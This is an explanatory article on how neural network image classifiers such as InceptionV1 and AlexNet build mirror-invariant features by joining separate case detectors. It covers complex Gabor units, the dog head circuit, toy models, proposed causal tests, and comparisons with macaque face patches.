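# Union over cases: how neural networks build invariant features from specific detectors

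## What a union over cases is

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label. If the picture shows a dog in profile, the label should be "dog" whichever way the dog faces. But mirroring the picture changes the value of nearly every pixel and puts the snout where the back of the head was. To give both pictures the same label, the classifier has to remove the difference between them somewhere between the pixels and the label.

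A union over cases is one way for a neural network to recognize something regardless of which version of it appears. The network first detects each version separately, for example with one detector for left-facing dog heads and another for right-facing ones. A later unit takes input from both detectors and fires when either does. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described this pattern in the image classifier InceptionV1 and named it "unioning over cases" in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay in the online journal Distill.

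### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers at Google designed InceptionV1 in 2014. It was trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, about 100 of them dog breeds. The network has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for people to examine one at a time. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well".

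A neuron in such a network is a short calculation. It multiplies the activities x₁, x₂, … of neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results together with a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit". The neuron fires when y is above zero.

InceptionV1 is also convolutional, which means that it repeats the same calculation at every position in the image. The link between an earlier feature and a later one is therefore often a small grid of weights, five by five for instance, with one weight for each relative position. Where the weight is positive, the earlier feature excites the later one if it occurs at that spot; where it is negative, it inhibits it. People can read these grids almost as pictures. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation,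 Olah and colleagues found a curve-shaped band of positive weights, so the later unit responds to short pieces of curve strung along a longer one. (The grids simplify slightly. Many of them multiply together two successive sets of weights and leave out the ReLU between them.)

A *feature* is a property of the input that a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. A *circuit motif* is a pattern of connections that recurs in many circuits, whatever features they contain. Union over cases is a proposed circuit motif.

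The word "motif" comes from systems biology, where it has a stricter meaning. Milo, Alon and colleagues introduced it there in 2002 for a wiring pattern that occurs in a real network significantly more often than in randomized versions of that network. Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019), in *Network motifs and their origins*, point out that ecologists had been running the same test for years. The researcher counts the pattern in the observed network, counts it again in many shuffled networks that keep each node's number of connections, and computes

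z = (C_obs − μ) / σ

where C_obs is the observed score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the shuffled networks. A z above 1.96 or so means that the pattern is more common than chance would make it.

*Zoom In* gives no such count. Its claim that union over cases is a motif rests on its authors repeatedly seeing the pattern while reading circuits. Counting would also be hard because many connections in a neural network have some small weight, so someone must first decide which ones to include. As Olah noted in his talk, biologists study motifs in very sparse graphs, where most possible connections are absent and a pattern is either there or not. He listed the extent of motifs in neural networks as an open question.

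### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, g for a transformation such as mirroring or rotating, and gx for the transformed image. Let f be the function from an image to the activity of some unit or group of units. Then f is *invariant* under g if

f(gx) = f(x)

so that the response stays the same, and *equivariant* if

f(gx) = g f(x)

so that the response changes in a matching way. On the right-hand side of the second equation g acts on the activities, usually by changing which unit has which activity.

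Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each responds to the same kind of curve, with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own orientation, so f(x) is a list of ten numbers, one per detector. Rotating the image by a tenth of a turn moves the numbers one place along the list, as the detector that was firing stops and its neighbour starts. The family as a whole is therefore equivariant to rotation, at least approximately, although no single detector is invariant to it. Other families have "holes", where an expected rotated or mirrored copy is missing.

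An equivariant family is most of the way to an invariant unit. Suppose that g only reorders the list of activities, as in the curve example, and let s be any function that ignores the order of its inputs, such as their sum or their maximum. Then

s(f(gx)) = s(g f(x)) = s(f(x))

The first step uses equivariance, and the second uses the fact that s does not depend on order. A unit that computes s is invariant even though none of its inputs are.

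In a union over cases, s behaves like a logical OR. Suppose two case detectors, c₁ and c₂, each output 1 when their case is present and 0 otherwise, and the later unit computes ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − t) for some threshold t. With t = 0.5, the unit fires when at least one case is present. With t = 1.5, it fires only when both are present, which is a logical AND. Both versions have the same wiring, and swapping c₁ and c₂ doesn't change the output of either, so invariance alone doesn't prove that a unit computes a union.

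### The simplest instance: complex Gabor units

The smallest example in InceptionV1 involves only the first two layers. The first, conv2d0, consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out at the edges. Its response g is large and positive when the image has an edge that matches the stripes in orientation and in which side is light, and large and negative when light and dark are swapped. The ReLU turns that negative response into zero, so the neuron doesn't respond to the swapped edge. A second neuron detects the swapped edge because it has the same weights multiplied by −1, which makes its response −g.

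Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, worked out why such pairs form. They matched each first-layer filter in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, with the filter most opposed to it. The two were far closer to exact opposites than random filters would be, though the effect faded in deeper layers. The researchers argued that ReLU erases negative responses, so a network that needs both signs has to learn the same filter twice, with opposite signs. They then built networks in which a single filter passes on both ReLU(g) and ReLU(−g), so the second filter is unnecessary. The pairs no longer appeared, which is good evidence for the explanation.

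In the next layer, conv2d1, some units take positive input from both members of a pair. If the two weights are equal and the threshold is zero, the result is

ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|

An edge with g = 3 gives 3 + 0, and the same edge with light and dark swapped gives 0 + 3. A complex Gabor unit therefore responds equally to both, but still responds most strongly to edges of one orientation. Its two inputs can never both be positive at the same spot, so their sum equals their maximum and the OR is exact. The ReLU has to come first to turn the two cases into separate detectors. Without it, the unit would add g to −g and always get zero.

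The layer conv2d1 has a single weight for each pair of features instead of a grid of weights, so each of its units, including the complex Gabor, only combines features found at the same place in the image. Spatial pooling instead sums, averages or takes the maximum of one feature's activity over many places. Pooling makes a response depend less on where a thing is, but it cannot combine an edge detector with the detector for the opposite edge.

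The real units take input from several Gabor filters of similar orientation and from their negatives, which makes them fairly tolerant of the edge's exact position. Their name recalls the complex cells of visual neuroscience. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (Lian, Almasi and colleagues, 2021) recounts how, about 60 years ago, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of neuron in the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell responds to stripes of one orientation when the light and dark bands fall in the right places. A complex cell also has a preferred orientation, but it responds to a wide range of band positions, or *phases*. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell pools simple cells that share an orientation and differ in phase.

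A standard way to model this is the same sum as above with more terms. The model complex cells in *Object recognition in primates* add up simple cells at four phases, a quarter of a cycle apart, after each has passed through a ReLU. For a striped pattern of strength A at phase φ the total is

|A cos φ| + |A sin φ|

which never falls below A and never rises above about 1.41A. With only one opposed pair the response would be |A cos φ|, which drops to zero a quarter of a cycle from its peak. So a single pair is enough to ignore which side is light, while ignoring the exact position of the edge takes at least one more pair. The classical "energy model" of complex cells squares the two responses instead of taking absolute values, and since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 its output does not vary with phase at all. Lian and colleagues caution that only some real complex cells are as invariant as that.

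A network could skip the separate detectors and have every filter output |g| from the start. Shang and colleagues tried this on two collections of small images. On the one with 100 categories, the absolute-value network got 37.2% of test images wrong on average, while the network that kept both signs apart got 36.2% wrong with half as many parameters. On the one with ten categories, the figures were 10.3% and 9.4%. The gap is only about one percentage point, and on the harder set the absolute-value network still did better than an ordinary ReLU network, which got 38.5% wrong. Even so, the results suggest that information about which side is light is somewhat useful to later layers, and that joining the two cases everywhere at once makes the network less accurate.

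### Why a circle detector is not a union

InceptionV1 also builds circle detectors out of curve detectors. Each curve detector excites the circle unit from the part of the ring where its arc belongs. For example, the detector for arcs that bulge upwards excites it from the top, and the detector for arcs that bulge to the left excites it from the left. Rotating a circle about its center doesn't change it, so the circle unit's response is invariant to rotation, even though the unit is built from an equivariant family of curve detectors.

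An arc is a part of a circle, not a version of one, so a unit that detects circles needs the top, bottom and sides together, each in its place. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simple and complex cells revisited*, make the same distinction in the visual cortex, where simple cells perform AND-like operations that make a response selective and complex cells perform OR-like operations that make it invariant. *The sifting of visual information in the superior colliculus*, a study of a visual area in the midbrain, proposes a model that uses both operations in sequence. An AND across inputs first makes a detector for an approaching object at one place in the visual field, and an OR across many such detectors then makes a response that does not depend on the place.

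The distinction is somewhat less sharp in real units. A circle detector computes a weighted sum, so it will usually respond to some degree to three quarters of a ring. The two kinds of circuit differ in how much effect one input has on its own. A single edge that is light on the left can drive a complex Gabor unit as strongly as any edge can, while a single arc supplies a small share of the input a circle unit receives from a full circle.

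In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues group both kinds as "equivariant→invariant" circuits. This is correct as a statement about symmetry, because in both kinds the weights rotate or flip along with the input features while the output unit stays the same. Most of the examples there assemble parts around a center, as when color-contrast detectors combine into a unit for green surrounded by purple, or early line detectors into a small circle. The dog head circuit accepts alternatives, since either a left-facing or a right-facing detector can activate the same unit. A circuit in which color contrasts feed line detectors also does this in part. Horizontal color contrasts of every hue excite a horizontal line detector and vertical ones inhibit it, so the circuit is a union over hue that stays selective for orientation.

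Counting all "equivariant→invariant" circuits as unions would therefore greatly overstate the number of unions. The two kinds of circuit also fail differently. Removing one case detector from a union stops the later unit from responding to that case but leaves its response to the others unchanged, whereas removing one curve detector from a circle circuit slightly weakens the response to every complete circle. A firing circle unit is evidence that most of the parts are present, while a firing union unit is evidence only that some case is present, and its activity alone does not show which. The cases joined by an OR also don't have to be related. The same arithmetic that joins two views of a dog's head could join a dog's head to a car, and a neuron that responds to unrelated things in this way is polysemantic.

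## How the dog head circuit joins left-facing and right-facing detectors

The dog head circuit in InceptionV1 joins left-facing and right-facing heads over four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. These cases are much more complicated than the two opposite edges that a complex Gabor unit joins in a single step. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one with units that respond to heads facing left and the other with units that respond to heads facing right. The circuit ends in units that receive excitation from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

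Olah and colleagues note in their article on equivariance that families of rotated detectors become less prominent in the middle layers, while horizontally flipped pairs, including a pair of dog snout detectors, become prevalent. This is presumably because dogs in photographs face left about as often as right but are rarely upside down.

### Keeping the two sides apart

Within a pathway, units excite later units that detect heads facing the same way. They also inhibit units that detect heads facing the other way, so evidence for a right-facing head lowers the response of the left-facing detectors. This happens at each step and sharpens the contrast between the two sides.

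The weights also depend on position. Some units detect a head together with a neck, but only when the head is on a particular side. A left-facing dog's head is to the left of its neck, so the left-facing unit responds when the head is on the left of its window. The right-facing unit has the mirrored arrangement. Like a circle detector, each of these units is closer to an AND than to an OR, because it requires both parts in the right positions.

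### Where the snouts meet

The last step, the OR, also depends on position. A head detector responds around the middle of the head, and the snout is off to one side. Olah and colleagues found that left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final unit from regions that extend in different directions from its center, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

If the snout is two grid steps from the middle of the head, it lands on the final unit's position when the middle of the head is two steps to the right of that position for a left-facing dog, or two steps to the left for a right-facing one. The final unit therefore loses the information about which way the head faces, but its activity still marks roughly where the snout is. Spatial pooling over the same area would blur that position.

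The two grids of weights are mirror images of each other, and this makes the final unit invariant. Let L(p) and R(p) be the activities of the left-facing and right-facing detectors at horizontal position p, measured from the final unit's center. The unit adds up

Σₚ [ w(p) L(p) + w(−p) R(p) ]

Mirroring the image about that center replaces L(p) with R(−p) and R(p) with L(−p). The sum becomes

Σₚ [ w(p) R(−p) + w(−p) L(−p) ]

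which has the same terms in a different order. The result is exact only if the two detectors are exact mirror images. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of such a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, so the real unit is probably only approximately invariant.

### A toy version of the circuit

A toy calculation shows what the inhibition does. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head at some place in the image and r the evidence for a right-facing one. Each could be, for instance, the share of eyes, fur and snout that lie where such a head would have them. Then let

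L = ReLU(l − 0.8r)

R = ReLU(r − 0.8l)

U = ReLU(L + R − 0.2)

L and R are the two case detectors, and U is the final unit.

| Image | l | r | U | U without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right-facing head | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jumble of parts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both heads at full strength | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

For the jumble, L and R are each 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. They add up to 0.2, which the threshold removes. Without the inhibition, they are 0.5 each and add up to 1, the same as for a proper head. U then depends only on the total evidence, l + r, so a single, less selective detector would work just as well as the two.

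Inhibition lets the circuit reject the jumble and still respond to a faint or half-hidden head. For example, a left-facing head at half strength (l = 0.5, r = 0) gives U = 0.3. A high threshold on each side would reject the jumble, but it would also reject such heads.

Olah and colleagues write that the inhibition gives the circuit "some XOR like properties". XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the toy circuit, adding a complete right-facing head to a complete left-facing one lowers U from 0.8 to 0.2, whereas an OR would stay on. If the inhibition had a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, L + R would equal |l − r|, which is zero whenever the two sides match. Stronger inhibition therefore makes the unit less like an OR and more like an XOR. The difference probably matters little in ordinary photographs, since two opposite-facing heads seldom occupy the same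 spot, and two dogs standing apart activate the detectors at different positions.

A simpler way for a network to detect dog heads facing either direction would be to look for eyes, fur and a snout close together in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues expected that gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors, might produce something like this, and were "somewhat surprised" that the network learned to separate the two sides. The toy circuit suggests that this separation reduces false detections when the parts are in the wrong arrangement. The essay does not test whether that benefit is why training produced the circuit.

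### The evidence and its gaps

Some of the evidence about what individual units detect comes from feature visualization. A researcher starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a unit fire more, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activity. Olah used this method on unit 409 of layer mixed4b, which fires for photographs of dog heads. The unit might instead be a snout detector with a large window or a detector of some fur texture that only heads have. The optimized image contained a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which fits a head detector better than either alternative.

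The optimized image for the pose-invariant head detector shows a dog's parts in an impossible geometry, so it hardly resembles a real dog. Dataset examples, the ImageNet photographs to which a unit responds, show how the unit behaves on real images and can reveal a second, unrelated kind of image that also activates it. Olah and colleagues also mention rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but give no measurements. Such renders could show the left-facing detector turning off and the right-facing one turning on as the head rotates, while the final unit stays active.

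The evidence that these units form a union comes from the weights, and there are three gaps in it.

One is that the two pathways are not the only route. In a footnote, Olah and colleagues acknowledge more direct pathways by which parts of heads influence the later head detectors without passing through the left and right units. How much this matters depends on how strong those pathways are. Suppose that in the toy circuit the final unit also receives half of the total evidence directly:

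U = ReLU(L + R + 0.5(l + r) − 0.2)

A proper head now gives 1.3 and the jumble gives 0.5, more than a third of the full response. A strong enough bypass would turn the final unit back into a jumble detector, even with both pathways intact. The bypass might also help with front views. A dog looking straight at the camera gives similar evidence on both sides, so the original toy unit would barely respond to it, and the real unit may need another route to detect it.

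The multiplied weights in the diagrams leave out the ReLU in a narrow intermediate layer. Suppose an intermediate unit computes ReLU(a − b), where a comes from a left-facing detector and b from a right-facing one, and passes the result on with a weight of 1. The multiplied weights are then +1 for a and −1 for b. But when a = 0 and b = 1, the unit contributes 0, not −1. The right-facing detector can cancel excitation that passes through the same unit, but it cannot reduce excitation that arrives by another route. Some of the inhibition between the two sides could therefore be weaker than it appears in the diagrams.

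The third gap is that no one seems to have fully tested the circuit by editing the network. Olah and colleagues planned a later article that would analyze the circuit in depth and check their account by changing the weights, but none of the nine articles Distill lists in the series is about this circuit. The one on equivariance shows only the circuit's last step, as one of many examples. On a slide in a 2020 talk, Olah did report that dropping the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is what we would expect from a union, and it seems to be the only published causal evidence on the circuit. But the slide gives no numbers and does not mention left-facing animals, which should be unaffected if the circuit is a union. The result also concerns the network's final label, which depends on much else besides the invariant head detector.

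### Could a different circuit fit equally well?

When a circuit passes its tests, other circuits may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and enumerated every possible explanation of a certain form. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each subnetwork's neurons could be consistently labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. In further experiments, the typical number of explanations rose steeply as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one explanation.

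In the toy dog circuit, unit U outputs 0.8 for one head and 0.2 for two, so its label depends on the threshold above which it counts as "on". With a threshold of 0.1, U is on in both cases and computes an OR, but with a threshold of 0.5, it is on only for one head and computes an XOR. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because reporting both values leaves nothing out.

Different circuit diagrams can also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models doing the same copying task, with common words in some runs and rare words in others. The connections that seemed specific to one kind of word also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

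This weakens the objection because two researchers who draw the dog head circuit differently may both be describing the same computation. It also strengthens the objection because a division shown in a diagram, such as left and right pathways, may not exist in the computation. Running each pathway on images of heads facing the other way would test this directly. If the left pathway alone handles right-facing heads well, the two are not separate cases. Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected units, instead of only the selected connections, inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test of the dog head circuit that also kept them all could reintroduce the bypass.

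The bypass is the serious form of the problem for this circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. The output still equals X if either node is removed. So A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the behaviour, and a preference for the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, when it would be 0 if B alone determined it. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the pair.

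The ambiguity is between two routes to the final unit, one through the left-facing and right-facing detectors and one through the bypass, since either might be enough on its own. The two detectors are not A and B here, because they don't copy the same input, and photographs of dogs facing each way activate them separately. More photographs of intact dogs would not resolve the ambiguity, because both versions of the toy circuit score 0.8 on every clean head and differ only on jumbles and under interventions.

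The result of an intervention also depends on which values the experimenter substitutes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons of a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them had removed a general signal that the model relied on, not the specific answer. This is less of a worry for a dog head detector, which should be at or near zero for most photographs, but values taken from other photographs are still the safer choice. In a toy network, *poking and editing the circuits* found that ordinary values in neurons outside a proposed circuit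 had little effect on the behaviour, while extreme values there broke every candidate circuit, including the best one.

Four edits to InceptionV1 would separate a union from a detector that mostly reads loose parts through the bypass:

| Edit | If the final unit is a union | If it mostly reads loose parts |
|---|---|---|
| Give the right-facing detectors their values from a photo without a dog | It responds only to left-facing heads | It still responds to both |
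| In a photo without a dog, give the left-facing detectors their values from a photo of a left-facing dog | It responds as if to a dog | It hardly responds |
| Give the bypass its values from a photo without a dog | It still responds to both | It stops responding |
| Remove the negative weights between the two sides | It responds more to jumbled heads | It changes little |

The result may well be mixed, in which case the sizes of the changes would show how much each route contributes. Only the last edit tests whether the inhibition does what the toy circuit suggests.

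*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many trials such a test needs. Let D be the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false, and let α be the accepted risk of a false claim. Any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. A finite number of trials is enough if D is positive, though it can be large when the rival mechanisms are nearly indistinguishable. For the two toy circuits on clean heads, D is zero, so no number of trials is enough. He, Wu and colleagues applied the method to language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about the models' circuits. InceptionV1 is far smaller, so its size should not prevent running the test on the dog head circuit.

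## Whether other networks and brains use the same pattern

The dog head circuit is in one network, InceptionV1. Union over cases counts as a motif if it recurs in several circuits, even if they are all in that network. Universality is the separate hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and it needs evidence from other networks.

The evidence for this pattern within InceptionV1 is reasonable. Besides dog heads, the network joins opposite edges in its complex Gabor units and contrasts of every hue in its line detectors. It also has many families of detectors that a later unit could join. For example, Olah and colleagues list long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head detectors, though they don't show a unit that combines them.

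Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The same networks contained high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Neither example involves dog heads or a union over cases.

According to the essay, better evidence would be matching features in several layers of several networks, connected by similar weights. Matching individual neurons isn't enough, because two neurons in different networks can fire for nearly the same photographs and still detect different things, as a fur detector and a dog body detector would. For the dog head circuit, a researcher would need to find left-facing, right-facing and joint head detectors in another network, such as VGG19, with mirrored weights between them. A forum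 post about the essay claimed, without giving such evidence, that convolutional networks in general fairly consistently detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then join the two.

The evidence for the separate detectors is broader than the evidence for the union. Olah and colleagues report at least some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images. They also trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. The network learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, but its accuracy was terrible. Because the copies were built in, the experiment is better evidence of which features form than of whether networks make rotated copies without being forced to.

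### Three routes to invariance

A classifier can give a picture and its mirror image the same label without containing a union. One alternative is a *symmetric channel*. A channel is one feature's activity at every position in the image, and it is symmetric if the weights that produce it are their own mirror image. Such a channel responds equally to a nose pointing left and a nose pointing right, so the network doesn't need a separate detector for each direction.

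Spatial pooling can also help produce mirror invariance, but it only handles changes in position. Mirroring a picture moves a nose to the other side of the image and reverses the way it points. Summing a nose channel over all positions removes the effect of the move, but if the channel detects only left-pointing noses, its total still drops when a picture of one is mirrored. Pooling therefore produces mirror invariance only if something earlier, such as symmetric weights or a union, makes the channel respond equally to both directions.

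Some theory bears on which routes are possible. Take a network F that is exactly invariant to mirroring, so that F(gx) = F(x), and let its first-layer neurons compute ReLU(w₁·x + b₁), ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) and so on. Mirroring the image has the same effect on these sums as mirroring the weights:

w·(gx) = (gw)·x

A second network with mirrored first-layer weights and everything else unchanged therefore computes F(gx), which equals F(x). Suppose the weights are identifiable, meaning that only one set of weights can compute F, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. The mirrored weights must then be the original weights in a new order, so every first-layer neuron either is its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner.

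*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) extends this kind of result to whole networks, including ones that use attention. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) showed that without such a condition, an equivariant network can have layers that are not equivariant. They nevertheless conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will become equivariant layer by layer.

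This makes mirrored partners in different networks less surprising, but it doesn't predict unions, because a layer made up entirely of symmetric neurons also satisfies the theorem. Where there are partners, the network must weight them equally by the time it computes the label, but equal weights are compatible with an AND as well as an OR. Real classifiers are also only roughly invariant.

### Rotated copies in other classifiers

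Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured how often networks learn separate copies of a feature. They rotate an image and compare each channel's response with the responses to the original:

invariance of channel c = S( f(gx)_c , f(x)_c )

equivariance of channel c = the maximum over all channels k of S( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_k )

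S is the correlation between two activity maps. If one channel responds to strokes at every angle, both scores are high. If a layer has one channel for horizontal strokes and another for vertical ones, only the equivariance score is high, because the matching response is in a different channel.

They trained a network with seven convolutional layers of 20 channels each on three versions of a handwritten digit dataset. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, since an 8, for example, looks much the same upside down. In the first version, the digits stayed upright. In the second, they turned each digit by a random multiple of 90 degrees and kept its label. In the third, the network had to name both the digit and its rotation. They repeated each experiment three times and measured the scores on 2,000 images.

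In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance. The choice of task made no significant difference there, even though one of the three tasks rewarded ignoring the rotation and another rewarded noticing it. Rotated copies of detectors evidently form whether or not the network has to join them later, probably because upright digits already contain strokes at many angles. This supports the first half of the pattern, that networks build separate detectors for separate cases. But the researchers didn't examine the detectors' outgoing weights, so the result doesn't show a union. In the two tasks with rotated digits, equivariance rose again only in the final part of the network, after global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image.

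The gap may be overstated. The equivariance score takes the best match among all channels, so it is high partly by chance. If correlations between unrelated channels varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 20 would average about 0.37. The same measurement on an untrained network would show how much of the gap this explains. The printed invariance formula also compares the two maps without rotating one to align with the other, which would make invariance look too low. The actual calculation probably did include the rotation, since a test network with rotationally symmetric filters correctly got a perfect invariance score.

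Bruintjes and colleagues also compared six ImageNet classifiers. Four were convolutional, including Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The others were a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them through attention, and MLP-Mixer, which mixes patches without attention. All six had rotated copies of features in their early layers. The ViT and MLP-Mixer had less rotation equivariance than the convolutional networks in their intermediate layers, yet after global pooling the ViT had the most of all six. Inception-V3 and ResNeXT-101 had the most in the intermediate layers and the least at the end. A network can therefore reach a fairly invariant output without many clean rotated copies in its intermediate layers. None of these measurements involve mirroring, the transformation that matters for the dog head circuit.

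### Mirror-symmetric responses in AlexNet

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) studied mirroring directly in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*. They rendered 3D models from nine viewpoints, in steps of 22.5° from one profile (−90°) to the other (+90°). The models came from nine categories (faces, chairs, airplanes, tools, animals, cars, boats, fruits and flowers), with 25 models in each, for a total of 2,025 images.

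For each object and each layer of AlexNet, they filled a nine-by-nine table D with the dissimilarity of the layer's responses to every pair of views. They then flipped the table left to right, so that each view changed places with its mirror image, and correlated the two versions:

index = average over objects of r(D, Dᴴ), where Dᴴ(j, k) = D(j, 10 − k)

The frontal view is left out because it is its own mirror image. The index is 1 if a layer distinguishes a profile from a frontal view but responds identically to the two profiles. If the layer responds identically to all views, D contains only noise and the index is near zero. The index is about −0.67 for a layer whose response changes steadily as the head turns, so that dissimilarity is proportional to the angle between views.

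For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the index stayed below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers and was sometimes negative. It jumped above 0.6 at fc6, the first layer whose units take input from every position in the image. Cars and boats scored high from the first layer, since their fronts and backs look roughly alike and even a side view is nearly symmetric. Fruits and flowers scored low in every layer because they look similar from all sides. In an untrained AlexNet the index hardly changed from layer to layer, so the jump depends on training.

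An earlier study reported units with mirror-symmetric tuning in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed that such units exist, but found that many units with asymmetric tuning also met the earlier study's criterion. Under a stricter criterion, the trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units in layer fc6 as untrained networks did.

To find out which part of training matters, they trained four copies of a smaller network on different data:

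| Training data | Are mirror images in the same class? | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles) | Yes | Considerable |
| House-number digits | Mostly not applicable, since few digits are symmetric | Very low |
| The same digits, half of them mirrored, with labels unchanged | Yes | Considerable |
| The same mirrored digits, with ten new labels for them | No | Low |

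The last two rows are the most informative because both networks saw the same images, so the difference between them comes from whether the task required them to treat mirror images alike. All four networks reached between 80% and 89% accuracy, so it is unlikely that any of them failed to learn. Even a network trained only on digits developed mirror-symmetric responses to faces.

The fc6 units could have learned weights that match left views with right views. To check, the researchers replaced fc6 with global average pooling, which has no learned weights, and the index stayed about the same. So the convolutional layers must already do most of this matching, and pooling only has to remove information about position.

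### Why this is closer to a jumble of parts

The researchers call those convolutional layers "reflection-equivariant", but they measure something different from the equivariance of the dog head detectors. They mirror the image and check whether *the same* channel produces a mirrored map. A left-facing head detector fails this test because its right-facing partner responds to the mirrored image instead. The table compares the same-channel score with the best-match score from the rotation study, applied here to mirroring.

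| Channel | Match with its own mirrored map | Best match with any channel's mirrored map |
|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head detector with a right-facing partner | Low | High |
| Union of the two | High | High |
| Detector with symmetric weights | High | High |
| Detector for a loose jumble of head parts | High | High |

In a trained AlexNet, the same-channel score for horizontal mirroring rose from layer to layer and was higher than the scores for vertical mirroring and 90-degree rotation. It was slightly above zero even for images of random noise, where an untrained network scored zero, so it partly reflects the learned weights and not just symmetry in the images. We would expect a gradual rise if unions kept joining mirrored partners as depth increased, but symmetric detectors and jumble detectors would produce the same rise.

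In another experiment, Farzmahdi and colleagues greyed out random parts of each picture thousands of times to find which pixels drove a unit's response. The mirror-symmetric tuning survived when they kept only the most important pixels and disappeared when they removed those pixels. It also largely survived when they kept the most important quarter of the pixels, grouped into connected patches, and moved the patches to random places. Most of the effect therefore comes from local features, such as a nose in profile or a car wheel, wherever they are in the picture.

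This is close to the jumble detector that, according to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 could easily have used for dog heads. Pooling accepts a jumble, which the inhibition in the toy circuit rejects.

The shuffling test isn't conclusive. It compares how symmetric the tuning is before and after shuffling, but a unit could respond much more weakly to scrambled faces while still responding equally to left and right views. Each patch also keeps its own contents in order, so a nose detector could itself be a small union of detectors for left-pointing and right-pointing noses. A good way to compare the two mechanisms would be to run the same test on InceptionV1's final dog head unit and record how strongly it responds.

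### Face patches in the macaque brain

Farzmahdi and colleagues were trying to explain how neurons in monkeys respond to faces seen from different angles. Macaques have several small areas of visual cortex, called face patches, in which most neurons respond to faces. In 2010, Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao reported that neurons in the middle patches (ML and MF) responded to particular views of a face. Neurons in a patch further forward (AL) still preferred some views but responded similarly to left and right profiles. Neurons in the patch furthest forward (AM) responded to the identity of the face from any angle. Responses also began later in each successive patch.

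The order resembles that of the dog head circuit, where separate views are detected first and a response to both mirror images comes later. When Farzmahdi and colleagues compared the recordings with AlexNet, the middle patches matched the last convolutional layers best, and AL matched fc6 best. They also split the network's responses into a part that stays the same when the image is mirrored and a part that changes. The first part accounted for nearly all of the match with AL and AM.

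But the recordings show only what the neurons respond to, and don't identify which neurons drive them. An AL neuron could combine left-profile and right-profile neurons from the middle patches, which would be a union, or it could pool smaller features over a large area, as fc6 does. Older explanations attribute the similarity to connections between the two halves of the brain, which are roughly mirror images, or to a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons active together. All of these predict similar responses to the two profiles.

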